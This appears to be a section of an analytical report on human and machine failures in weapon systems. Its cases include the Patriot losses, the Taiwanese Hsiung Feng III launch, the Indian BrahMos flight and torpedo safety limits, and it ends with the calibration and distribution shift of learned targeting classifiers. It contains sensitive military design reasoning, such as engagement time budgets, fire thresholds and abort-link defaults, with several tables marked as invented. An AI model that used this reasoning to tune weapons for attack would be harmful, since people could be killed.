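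The same batteries engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training, but it did not recommend abandoning automation. It also recommended fixing the IFF and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

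Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had more than 35 years' experience with the Army's air defence systems when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, attributed the two losses to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". That fits the board's findings. An operator who trusts a wrong label has made a mistake, but the Army had taught operators to trust the labels.

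### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates and to look less carefully for evidence against it. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

In the late 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use a computer aid in a simulated flying task. Some participants had an aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants who had it missed the event more often than those who didn't. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In a later experiment, participants made fewer of these errors if they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

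The participants were not under fire, so we can't infer from the experiments how often a missile crew would make the same mistake. The crew's position is probably harder in one respect, because the participants had instruments that they knew to be accurate, while an air defence operator may have only a radar track and an IFF system that sometimes fails. An operator who disagrees with the computer is then acting on a suspicion, and if the suspicion is wrong, a missile may hit the ship.

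The Patriot losses are the clearest example of the three, because the software supplied the wrong classification. On the Gettysburg, investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working. The operators there read too much into a missing reply, more than they followed a wrong recommendation. The Tehran case fits less well because, as far as is known, the operator classified the airliner himself, after his superiors had warned all units several times about incoming cruise missiles. He trusted the direction on his display, but he was also expecting an attack.

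Telling operators to be more sceptical is unlikely to be enough, since they would also doubt correct warnings. *Machine Failing* (2024), which covers the Patriot losses, looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy systems and develop software. It quotes a Navy review that criticised designers, after a 2017 collision, for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who had learned on older equipment. A display showing when the IFF last passed a test would give operators something specific to be sceptical about.

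### A budget of 67 seconds

Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 20 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. If the ship has to destroy the object at least 3 km away, and its missile averages 900 metres per second, the missile must launch about 13 seconds before the object would hit. That leaves the crew about 53 seconds for everything that comes before the launch.

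The times for the steps in this table are invented. In this example, the first missile fails to launch.

| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the radar track is real | 6 | 47 |
| Identify the object | 12 | 35 |
| Report it and get permission | 15 | 20 |
| Prepare a missile and send the ignition command | 5 | 15 |
| Wait to see whether the missile is only late | 4 | 11 |
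| Check the tube and choose another missile | 3 | 8 |
| Prepare the second missile and send the command | 5 | 3 |

The crew can launch a second missile with 3 seconds to spare, but only by relying on the first identification. A new identification would take 12 seconds, so the missile would leave 9 seconds too late. Before the failed launch, the crew had 15 seconds to spare, enough for a second identification. The failure and the check took 7 of those seconds, and the second launch takes another 5.

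These times are close to the real ones. In Tehran, 43 seconds passed between detection and the first launch, compared with 38 in this example. An anonymous source in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024) put the returning jet about 10 miles from the carrier (16 km if these are statute miles, 19 km if nautical). But a jet coming in to land flies much slower than 300 metres per second, so a crew that recognised it as slow would also have had more time.

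Which steps the crew has time for depends on the object's distance and speed. If the radar detects the object at 23 km instead of 20, there is just enough time for the fresh identification. If the object flies at 600 metres per second, the crew has only 25 seconds before its last useful launch, which is too short for the ship to complete the request for permission. If the object is a drone flying at 50 metres per second, the crew has more than five and a half minutes and little excuse for skipping a check.

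Faster software would help, though perhaps less than it seems. A computer could identify the object and look up the standing permission in a second or two, leaving plenty of time for another look. But if the IFF is broken, querying it again immediately will probably give the same result. The time is better used to watch the object, because a few more seconds of radar data may show that it is climbing, slowing down or turning towards a runway.

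The crew can also do some of the work in advance. If returning jets have to use an agreed corridor, an object's position is evidence of its identity. Canada's experts noted that some countries with older missile systems mark civilian air routes on their radar displays by hand and check them with their commanders. Iran could have closed the airspace over Tehran, which would have kept airliners off the operator's screen.

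### When the time runs out

If the crew runs out of time before it finishes its checks, the weapon or its operator follows a default, which is either to hold fire or to fire.

The better default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the object is an attacker, *A* the number of people likely to die if the crew wrongly holds fire, and *F* the number likely to die if it wrongly fires. Assuming a missile always destroys its target, firing causes fewer deaths on average if *p* is greater than *F* / (*A* + *F*). The values of *A* in the next table are invented, and the first two allow for the chance that other defences stop the attacker.

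| Situation | *A* | *F* | Fire only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warship at sea, and the object may be a friendly jet with a crew of two | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| An air defence unit near an airport, and the object may be an airliner with 176 people aboard | 20 | 176 | 90% |
| An attack on a parked vehicle that may be a bus with 10 passengers, and that can wait until tomorrow | 0.1 | 10 | 99% |

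A crew on a warship can therefore have good reason to fire on fairly weak evidence, while the operator near Tehran needed to be almost certain. When an attack can wait, holding fire is nearly always better because the target will probably still be there after another check. American policy also treats some defensive systems more leniently than other autonomous weapons.

This calculation is crude and can give answers that few commanders would accept. In the earlier IFF example, an object that did not answer a faulty system had a 17% chance of being a missile. That is above the 9% threshold, so by this calculation the crew should fire at all twelve objects, destroying ten friendly jets to stop two missiles. The threshold is useful only after the crew has used other evidence, such as height, speed and course, to tell the jets from the missiles.

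Firing by default has a more general problem. Crews are more likely to run out of time when their identification system or link to command malfunctions, which is also when a friendly aircraft is most likely to look hostile. A designer who estimates *p* from normal operations will therefore set the default too far towards firing.

If a weapon holds fire by default, a large attack can overload the crew or its communications and leave the weapon waiting for an answer when the ship most needs defending. This objection is serious for a ship alone at sea but weaker near a busy airport, where the people most at risk from a hasty shot are not those the weapon protects.

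The default should also depend on which step failed. *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* describes a Patriot test in July 2009 in which two of three interceptors failed to launch and the third hit its target. Carrying on was clearly right, since nobody doubted what the target was. When a launch fails but the identification is recent and sound, a ship under missile attack should usually fire the next missile. When the identification or the authorisation has failed, the weapon should hold unless the object meets narrow self-defence criteria that commanders set in advance. For example, a ship whose IFF has failed its self-test might fire automatically only at objects outside the return corridor that fly low, fast and straight at it.

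Someone has to decide how strictly to enforce a default of holding fire. A launcher near an airport could be locked until it receives a valid message from the coordination centre. In Tehran, that would have prevented both launches if Iran's account of the lost message is true. The same lock on a warship could leave it defenceless after a single radio fault, so the captain would need a way to override the lock.

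Stopping an engagement also needs a default. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed between a warning from the air and an order, more than four times the entire 67-second budget. One remedy would be to let any friendly pilot or watch officer halt new launches for a few seconds without approval while the captain decides whether to continue. During a real missile attack, even that pause could make the ship miss its last chance to fire, so the captain would need to be able to end it at once.

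## What should a weapon do if it loses its link or its target in flight?

A guided weapon in flight may depend on a radio link, which carries orders and target updates from the operator, and on a seeker, the sensor that tracks the target. If only the link fails, the weapon can often still hit the right target, but nobody can call it off. If only the seeker loses the target, an operator may be able to redirect the weapon. If both happen, the weapon does whatever its designers chose in advance. Designers have five main options.

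| Option | Information it needs | Parts that must work | People it endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the last known point | The weapon's position, and how old the target's position is | Navigation and steering | Whoever is at that point now |
| Search again | What distinguishes the target from everything near it | Seeker and steering | Anyone who resembles the target |
| Divert to a safe area | Where that area is, and whether it is still empty | Navigation, steering and enough fuel | People on the way there, or in the area unnoticed |
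| Land or ditch unarmed | Whether the warhead is safe | Fuze, and ideally steering | People at the point of impact, and later whoever finds the wreck |
| Self-destruct | What is underneath | An explosive charge and its trigger | People below, from fragments and burning fuel |

Continuing to the target's last known position works well against a fixed target such as a bridge, but badly against one that can move. If a missile loses a patrol boat that can travel 15 metres per second, the boat may be anywhere within 900 metres after one minute, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is about 10 square kilometres. If there is one other vessel for every 2 square kilometres, at random positions, and the seeker is equally likely to pick any vessel in the area, it will pick the patrol boat about 57% of the time after one minute, but only 20% of the time after two. A new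 search therefore needs strict limits on area and time, especially if a trained model does the searching.

Some weapons have such limits. Crews can program Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile to search only within a set area and to destroy itself if it finds no target there. Storm Shadow, a British-French cruise missile, compares what its sensor detects with stored data on the target. If the two don't match and bystanders are at risk, it can fly to a crash point that planners chose before launch. (American policy bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets when they lose their link.)

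A missile needs steering to reach a crash point but not to self-destruct. However, if it self-destructs just after launch, it scatters debris over its own base. A reasonable order for most missiles is to fly to a crash point while the steering works, self-destruct over empty ground or water if the steering fails, and otherwise come down unarmed. Searching for the target again should come first only if little else in the area could be mistaken for it.

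### A fishing boat off Penghu

On 1 July 2016, the Taiwanese corvette Chinchiang was docked at a naval base in Kaohsiung, where its crew was preparing for a simulated missile drill. A petty officer mistakenly launched a real Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. It hit a fishing boat about 75 km away, killing the boat's captain and injuring three other people.

The most detailed account is the *調查報告* (investigation report) by the Control Yuan, which investigates misconduct in Taiwan's government. Launch orders reach each missile through a connector called a fire plug. The crew had fitted training simulators to two of the ship's four missiles but attached fire plugs to all four. The maintenance instructions allowed a plug on a live missile only in test mode, with a supervisor present, and warned that the missile's battery might otherwise activate.

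During a test, the display on the missile console malfunctioned, and a chief petty officer had the plugs removed, which put the missiles in a safe state. But the sailor who removed the plugs left them in the radar room, where a petty officer found them and put all four back without supervision. After replacing the display panel, the chief told the petty officer to enter two simulated targets, then left him alone with the console in combat mode. The petty officer practised the launch sequence in a mode that makes several missiles arrive together. The software automatically selected missile 1, which had a simulator on it, and missile 3, which did not.

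Defense News (2016) quoted an anonymous defence ministry source who gave a slightly different version, in which the petty officer himself switched the console from simulation to combat mode. The missile had no real target to hit. The same source said the simulated target was 40 nautical miles northwest of the base, while the boat was southeast of the Penghu islands.

A weapon that loses its link or its target in flight could still find the wrong target. The Hsiung Feng III missile navigates by measuring its own motion, then switches on a radar to find a ship. Vice Admiral Mei Chia-shu said that the targeting system of one fired by accident had tracked a fishing boat and hit it directly, according to CSIS's *Hsiung Feng III*. The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile* explains that many anti-ship missiles fly to an area and search it without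 further help. Some newer ones compare images or combine several sensors to tell vessels apart, but the Hsiung Feng III does not.

The seeker greatly increased the risk. Suppose a missile comes down at random in an area of 100 square kilometres that contains one boat, and endangers the boat only if it lands within a 100-metre by 100-metre square around it. The chance that it endangers the boat is 1 in 10,000. If a working seeker searches the same area, that chance may be close to 100%.

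The warhead apparently played no part in the captain's death. Pan (2016), in *Judicial probe into missile launch continues*, reported that prosecutors found no sign of an explosion. The missile had entered near the bow and left through the stern, and the captain died of a head wound. A safe fuze would not have saved him, because a supersonic missile can kill by impact alone. When such a weapon ditches, it must therefore switch off its seeker as well as disarm its warhead.

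Nobody stopped the missile during its flight, which lasted just over two minutes according to Central News Agency's *Accidental firing of missile likely due to human error* (2016). The Control Yuan put the launch at 8:15 a.m., the first telephone reports at 8:16 and the opening of an emergency centre at 8:17. A commander with a working abort link might therefore have had about a minute to use it. But the Control Yuan's report does not discuss an abort command or whether the missile could have received one.

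The military's findings also dealt with the launch. Chen reported in *MND explains cause of missile incident* that the navy would improve its procedures and redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches. A court later sentenced three of the crew to between 14 months and two years in prison, according to Liberty Times Net. The Control Yuan considered the accident a navy-wide failure of internal controls. Two of the twelve ships in the class had drawn extra plugs for inspections and connected them to live missiles, and the inspectors had not objected.

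### A missile over Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched what was almost certainly a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. It crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, damaging property but injuring nobody. According to The Wire (2022), Pakistan's air force tracked it for 406 seconds, 224 of them over Pakistan. Indian sources placed the launch about 175 km from where Pakistan first detected the missile. If they were right, the flight took around ten minutes.

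India first blamed the launch on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Kadidal (2022) reported that a court of inquiry found in August that three officers had departed from standard procedures. The air force dismissed them. It later told the Delhi High Court that the crew knew the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box and failed to stop the launcher's commander. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reported that one of the dismissed officers disputed this account and claimed he could not have prevented the launch.

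These statements explain how the missile left its launcher but not why nobody stopped it afterwards. Three days after the crash, Pakistan asked in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Press Information Department, 2022) whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and why it had failed to work. India does not appear to have answered publicly.

Outside accounts conflict on whether the missile could have been stopped in flight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) concluded that the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so there was no way to abort the flight. But an analyst told South Asian Voices that test managers would have been able to order it to self-destruct, and an article in The Wire described a self-destruct or reprogramming option that analysts thought India should have used. One possible explanation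 is that test missiles carry a destruct system that operational ones lack. The air force called this one a "Combat Missile" in court, which is consistent with that explanation but does not confirm it.

The missile's stored flight plan, rather than an abort, may have limited the damage. Indian defence sources said the missile was following the path it would take in a conflict, but that "certain factors" kept any stored target out of danger. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that the missile may have contained wartime waypoints but no final target, and compared this to aiming nuclear missiles at the open ocean in peacetime. A harmless default destination diverts a weapon without needing a link or a decision during the flight. In this case, however, the destination was a populated part of a nuclear-armed neighbour.

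India could also have warned Pakistan, which requires no equipment on the missile. The two militaries have hotlines, but Pakistani officials said India did not use them. Airliners were flying close to the missile's path. With no explanation from India, Pakistan's air force reportedly grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put some of its bases on high alert. Even after the crash, India could have told Pakistan that no second missile was coming.

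### Torpedoes that turned back

Submarine crews faced a cruder version of this problem during the Second World War. In October 1944, the American submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese ship. The torpedo ran in a circle and hit Tang's stern, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. The submarine Tullibee had probably sunk the same way seven months earlier, with one survivor.

Tang's torpedo had no seeker and was supposed to run on a set course. A jammed rudder or some other steering fault probably caused its circular run. Later torpedoes carried a device to guard against such runs. It compares the torpedo's heading with its launch course and shuts the torpedo down if it turns too far, typically about 180 degrees. The device works without a link and without identifying anything. If a torpedo's motor started inside the tube, the crew could also shut it down by turning the submarine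 around, which took the torpedo past its limit.

Homing torpedoes needed further limits because a submarine's own propellers could attract them. Germany's acoustic torpedo ran straight for the first 400 metres before homing, and the crew that fired it had orders to dive and keep quiet. The American Mark 24, an anti-submarine torpedo dropped from aircraft, homed only below a set depth so that it would not attack surface ships.

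These limits prevent the weapon from attacking some targets, such as an enemy that passes behind the submarine. But they are much easier to test than a seeker's ability to tell friend from enemy, since testers need only check a heading, a distance or a depth. A similar limit for the Hsiung Feng III would keep its radar off outside an area that an officer had approved for attack. In peacetime there would be no such area, so the radar of a missile launched from the pier would stay off and the missile could not home on anything.

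### Self-destruction and what it leaves behind

A missile that ditches with its warhead unarmed still contains explosive. The most detailed international rules on leftover explosives cover mines and submunitions, the bomblets that a larger bomb, shell or rocket scatters. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1996) regulates mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans most weapons that scatter submunitions.

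| Term | Meaning in the treaties | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism destroys the munition | Fragments |
| Self-neutralisation (Amended Protocol II only) | A built-in automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable | An inoperable munition, usually with its explosive |
| Self-deactivation | An essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly | The same |

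Self-destruction and self-neutralisation both require a mechanism to work at the right moment. Self-deactivation relies on a part running out, so it is closer to fail-safe design.

Amended Protocol II requires that no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup self-deactivation feature, and the two mechanisms together must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. Clearance teams would still have to treat every remaining mine as live, because any that still work look the same as the rest.

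The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. It does not set a failure rate. The detection requirement treats a sensor as a protection, though in Taiwan a sensor led to a death. A sensor makes people safer when a bomblet would otherwise explode wherever it landed, but puts them at risk when a missile would otherwise fall into empty sea.

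*M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) studied an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct mechanism after its use in Lebanon in 2006. Tests had suggested that about 1% would fail, but in the field the figure was closer to 5 to 10%.

American mines in the 1991 Gulf War did better, but not as well as promised. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the reliability the Pentagon claimed, about 12 would have been duds, but a clearance contractor reported nearly 2,000 in one of seven sectors of Kuwait. Even if the other six sectors contained none, that is a failure rate of 1.7%. The count doesn't show how many of these mines could still have exploded, and the batteries in most had probably run out.

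Range tests tend to miss the effects of soft ground, thick vegetation and years in storage. If a submunition's self-destruct mechanism starts only after the main fuze has armed, a single fault in arming disables both. For the same reason, a missile designer should not rely on a self-destruct charge that shares its trigger or power supply with the warhead. Whatever the test results, the plan for a missile that comes down unarmed should include finding it.

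### Whether to build in an abort link

An abort link lets an operator stop a weapon after launch, for example when a supposed enemy ship turns out to be a ferry. But an enemy may jam the link, so the weapon needs a default. It can continue unless an operator tells it to stop, or abort unless an operator confirms the attack.

Suppose a military fires 1,000 missiles in a war, and its commanders want to recall 10 of them after launch. Suppose also that jamming cuts the link in 20% of flights, and that operators always send the right order in time when the link works. These figures are invented.

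| Design | Mistaken attacks that go ahead | Valid attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No abort link | 10 | 0 |
| Continue unless told to stop | 2 | 0 |
| Stop unless told to continue | 0 | 198 |

The first kind of link prevents 8 mistaken attacks without stopping any valid ones. Changing the default prevents 2 more mistaken attacks but also stops 198 valid ones, or 99 for each mistake it prevents. Few commanders would accept that, and an enemy who learned of the default would have good reason to jam more.

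The case for stopping by default is stronger in peacetime, when nearly every launch outside a planned test is a mistake and few valid attacks would be lost. Stopping by default also works without anyone having to notice the launch, find out who can abort it and send the order within a minute or two. The missiles in Taiwan and India both flew in peacetime, and stopping by default could have ended either flight early if there was a safe place for the missile to come down.

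Misuse is harder to quantify. An enemy might forge an abort order, or a confused officer might stop an interceptor that was about to save a ship. Coded messages that the weapon can authenticate make forgery much harder, but they don't prevent an officer's mistake. If the link can only stop a weapon, the worst result of misuse is usually a lost missile and whatever harm that missile was supposed to prevent. If the link can also assign a new target, misuse could turn the weapon against its owner or a third party. Redirecting a missile is useful in war, but it requires much stricter control than stopping one.

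For a weapon that can't stay in contact throughout its flight, a compromise is to require one confirmation shortly before the seeker switches on. If none arrived, the missile would fly to its crash point. Commanders could waive the confirmation in wartime, when jamming is likely, and rely on fixed limits of area and time instead. The wartime setting would need its own interlock, because a crew can leave a weapon in the wrong mode, as happened with the console on the Chinchiang.

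## What changes when a learned model chooses the target?

Whether a missile carries a heat seeker or an image classifier matters when the weapon has to identify an object, but not when its rocket motor fails to light. In one engagement, the weapon may have to identify an object before launch, before a retry, and again in flight if the missile loses its target. Fixed-function guidance and learned targeting both make mistakes at those moments. A learned model's mistakes are usually harder to predict, although it may avoid some that a simple seeker can't.

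### A wrong answer looks like a right one

Self-tests can often detect broken hardware. A failing battery, for example, delivers too little voltage, and a self-test can compare that voltage with a limit an engineer set. A classifier that mistakes a tractor for a tank passes every such test, because it runs the same way as when it correctly identifies a tank.

Fixed-function guidance can also go wrong without raising an alarm. A heat seeker that steers towards the sun has no fault to detect, and the Hsiung Feng III's radar seeker apparently worked normally when it found a fishing boat. But an engineer can read the heat seeker's rule and list other things that would satisfy it, such as the sun, a burning vehicle or a factory chimney. Planners can then forbid launches towards the sun. Nobody can write a complete list like this for an image classifier.

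The way many classifiers calculate their scores makes this worse. For each picture, the model computes a raw number *z* for every label and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The share for label *i* is exp(*zᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the labels. If the raw numbers for "tank", "truck" and "tractor" are 4, 1.2 and 0, the score for "tank" is 0.93. If they are −6, −8.8 and −10, the score is still 0.93, because it depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. A picture that hardly resembles any of the labels can therefore score as high as a clear picture of a tank.

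The shares also have to add up to 100%, so this model labels a school bus as one of its three vehicle types, even though it has no label for school buses. Some detectors score each label separately or include a "none of these" label. That helps, but they also learn what counts as a match from training pictures.

### What a confidence score is worth

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 pictures a score of 0.9, about 90 of the labels are correct. To check this, testers group the model's answers by score and count how many in each group are right. The table shows the result for an invented classifier trained on pictures taken in clear weather.

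| Score | Pictures in clear weather | Correct | Pictures in snow | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| About 0.75 | 300 | 225 (75%) | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| About 0.55 | 100 | 55 (55%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 1,000 | 530 (53%) |

In clear weather, the average score is 0.85 and 85% of the labels are correct. In snow, the average score drops only to 0.81, but accuracy falls to 53%. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the gap between score and accuracy in each group, averaged over all the pictures. It is 0 in clear weather and 0.28 in snow. If a weapon attacks only when the score is above 0.9, about 5% of its attacks in clear weather and 40% of those in snow are based on a wrong label.

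Snow is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. A shift can also come from a new kind of vehicle or a different mix of familiar ones. A change in the mix is easy to overlook because every picture may look normal. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of tanks and 10% of other vehicles as tanks. On a test range where half the vehicles are tanks, 90% of its "tank" labels are right. On a road where 1 vehicle in 20 is a tank, 1,000 vehicles include 50 tanks. The classifier labels 45 of those tanks and 95 other vehicles as tanks, so only 32% of its "tank" labels are right.

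Developers can test a model on newly labelled pictures and rescale its scores to match the results. The correction holds only for conditions like those in those pictures, so it is least reliable when the weapon meets something unexpected. A heat seeker also works badly in some conditions, such as a hot desert, but engineers can estimate from physics when a target will no longer stand out from the ground.

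### The Air Force's overconfident recogniser

The best-known military example of this problem comes from a US Air Force experiment. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reported a description of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer. A target recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor that looked almost straight down. In the second task, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was about 90%. Simpson attributed the failure to the training data.

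Press accounts have changed some details of the test. A 2026 Air Force Times article said the program was 25% accurate in "real conditions", but that figure came from a test. Defense One called the change between the two sensors a "subtle tweak", though the viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed. Simpson didn't say how many pictures the test used, and his remark about confidence could refer to the average score or the share of answers with a high score. The test illustrates distribution shift well, but we can't use it to estimate how often such programs fail.

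Armed forces also find it harder than car companies to fill gaps in their training data. A self-driving car company can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Developers therefore often add artificial pictures made from real ones. These artificial pictures are useful, but they are only as realistic as their makers' assumptions.

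More recent figures are available for the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built to help the Pentagon find and prioritise targets. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Analysts presumably do worse in these conditions too, so the drop doesn't show how much of the problem is specific to the model.

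### Looking again

A crew that doubts an identification will want a second look. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be wrong on all three of three looks only 0.1% of the time. But some objects may mislead it every time, such as a tractor whose loader arm resembles a gun barrel. If this happens in 8 of every 100 cases and random errors make up the rest of the 10%, the classifier will still be wrong on all three looks about 8% of the time.

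| Number of looks | All wrong if errors are independent | All wrong with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.001% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 8% |

If *s* is the fraction of cases with a shared cause and *r* is the error rate in the rest, the chance that *n* looks are all wrong is *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ⁿ. Here *r* is about 2.2%. Extra looks reduce only the second term.

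Agreement between looks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If half the vehicles in an area are tanks, and the model confuses tanks and tractors equally often, a single "tank" label is right 90% of the time. Three "tank" labels in a row would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent. Because the errors share a cause, the three labels are right about 91.5% of the time, so the two extra looks add only 1.5 percentage points.

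A missile camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 150 in five seconds. If the model labels all 150 "tank", the agreement might reassure the operator more than it should, because the model has judged nearly the same picture each time. The repetition still helps with brief problems such as glare or passing smoke.

This affects retries, because a defensible retry requires a fresh identification of the target. Running the same model again from the same place barely counts as one. Better evidence might come from a different type of sensor, a person with another view, or a fact unrelated to the vehicle's appearance, such as a sighting of it leaving a farmyard. A new viewing angle may also help, but the Air Force test shows that the model may never have learned what objects look like from that angle. Disagreement between two views is a good reason to hold fire, even when nobody knows which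 is right.

Adding a second weapon doesn't guard against a targeting error if both run the same model. If a hundred drones carry identical models, their agreement that a vehicle is a tank is little more reliable than one drone's answer. An article in Small Wars Journal compares the Patriot system's misidentification of a British Tornado in 2003 with errors buried in a model's training data, and predicts that such errors will spread through networks before a person can intervene. How fast they spread depends on whether the weapons wait for approval.

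### A sensor that half works

Complete sensor failures are fairly easy to handle, because simple software can detect a black picture or a missing signal. A partly failed sensor, however, keeps sending pictures. Salt may coat an infrared camera's window, for example, or weak cooling may make its pictures grainy. A person can often see that such a picture is damaged, but a classifier trained only on clean pictures may still return a label with a high score.

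Engineers can usually predict how a dirty window will affect a heat seeker. Less heat gets in, so the seeker finds its target later or not at all. A few faults have the opposite effect, such as a stuck bright pixel that looks like a heat source. With an image classifier, the same dirt could make tanks look like trucks or trucks look like tanks, depending on the scene.

A frozen picture is particularly deceptive. If the camera's processor hangs and keeps sending the last picture, the classifier will keep returning "tank, 0.93" while the missile flies towards whatever is there now, and the steady score will look like a good lock to an operator. Fixed software can catch this fault by comparing successive pictures, since the view from a moving missile should always change slightly.

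A model that combines sensors can also treat missing data from a failed sensor as evidence about the target. Suppose a model learned from matched daylight and infrared images. If the infrared camera fails and the software fills the gap with zeros, the model may treat the zeros as a very cold scene, which it learned to associate with parked vehicles.

Developers can prepare a model by damaging some of its training pictures or leaving out one sensor's data, but only for faults that somebody has thought of. The number of cases also grows quickly. A weapon with three sensors, each of which can be healthy, degraded or dead, has 27 possible combinations, and only one is fully healthy. Developers can learn little about the other 26 by testing that one.

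### Retraining changes more than the fault

When a heat seeker follows the wrong object, an engineer can change its targeting rule and work out which other cases the change affects. Ordinary software changes also cause unexpected faults, but engineers can trace them to particular lines of code. Retraining a classifier changes many parameters at once, and most of them affect more than one label.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 test pictures, and a retrained version mislabels 400. The new version may have fixed 250 old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If some of the new errors involve ambulances, the weapon has become more dangerous in that respect, even though it makes fewer errors overall. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions picture by picture, paying most attention to objects that the weapon must never attack.

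Testing each new version also takes a lot of work. As with a fuze's safety features, showing that a classifier mislabels a certain kind of civilian vehicle at most once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If developers retrain it every month and no earlier results carry over, they need about 36,000 trials a year for one kind of vehicle.

Leaving the model unchanged is also risky, because enemies change their vehicles and camouflage. *The Battle with Data*, an article for military planners, recommends tracking how current a system's training is. Commanders should also consider that record when deciding when to use the weapon. A model trained on summer pictures may no longer be acceptable after the first snow, even if nothing in the weapon has broken.

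An update can also fail partway, leaving some weapons with the old model and others with the new one. If the first missile fails to launch and the crew uses another, the second may choose a different target from the same picture. Even when both choose correctly, their scores may not be comparable, because retraining can change what a score of 0.9 means. A launcher that accepts any score above 0.9 would need that limit rechecked after every update.

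### When the trained model is safer

The strongest argument for learned targeting is that a simple seeker can be predictable and still kill the wrong people. A radar seeker that homes in on any large reflection will follow a fishing boat as readily as a warship. A trained model might recognise the boat and abort the attack.

Suppose 100 missiles with simple seekers are each heading for a different civilian boat, and all would hit. Adding a classifier that recognises 80 of the boats and diverts those missiles would reduce the number hit to 20. If the classifier also wrongly stopped 5% of attacks on warships, 50 of every 1,000 valid attacks would be lost. Many commanders would accept that loss, though perhaps not if their own ship were under attack.

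This classifier can only stop an attack that something else has started, so its errors can't create a new wrongful attack. Poor calibration is much less dangerous in that role than in a model that picks targets by itself. But the benefit could disappear if commanders came to rely on the classifier. If they allowed attacks in waters with five times as many civilian boats, the missiles would again hit about 100 of them.

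The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows both the appeal and the limits of such a check. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. CNN's sources said US Central Command had used outdated intelligence to create the coordinates. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame.

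A missile that flies to fixed coordinates can't detect that the building there is now a school. A trained model on board might, but a school inside a former military compound could look much like the buildings around it in the last seconds of flight. A check before launch seems more promising. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that some targeting experts hope automated comparisons with public services such as Google Maps could flag such sites for human review. The school had its own website, so public information was available for a comparison, which wouldn't have had to finish within seconds.

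### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how well learned targeting works against hidden targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times in a 2026 article carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. He and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said that an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians.

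| Claim | Who makes it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic targeting captures less than half of targets | Aero Center | It is a maker's estimate, though an unflattering one |
| An operator always commands the final strike | Several Ukrainian makers | Makers have a reason to reassure the public, and soldiers may use a drone differently |
| Operation Spiderweb's drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal | Just Security | It is a second-hand account of a secret operation |
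| Russia's V2U is autonomous | Ukrainian intelligence, cited by Just Security | Ukraine is at war with Russia, and a capability isn't proof of use |

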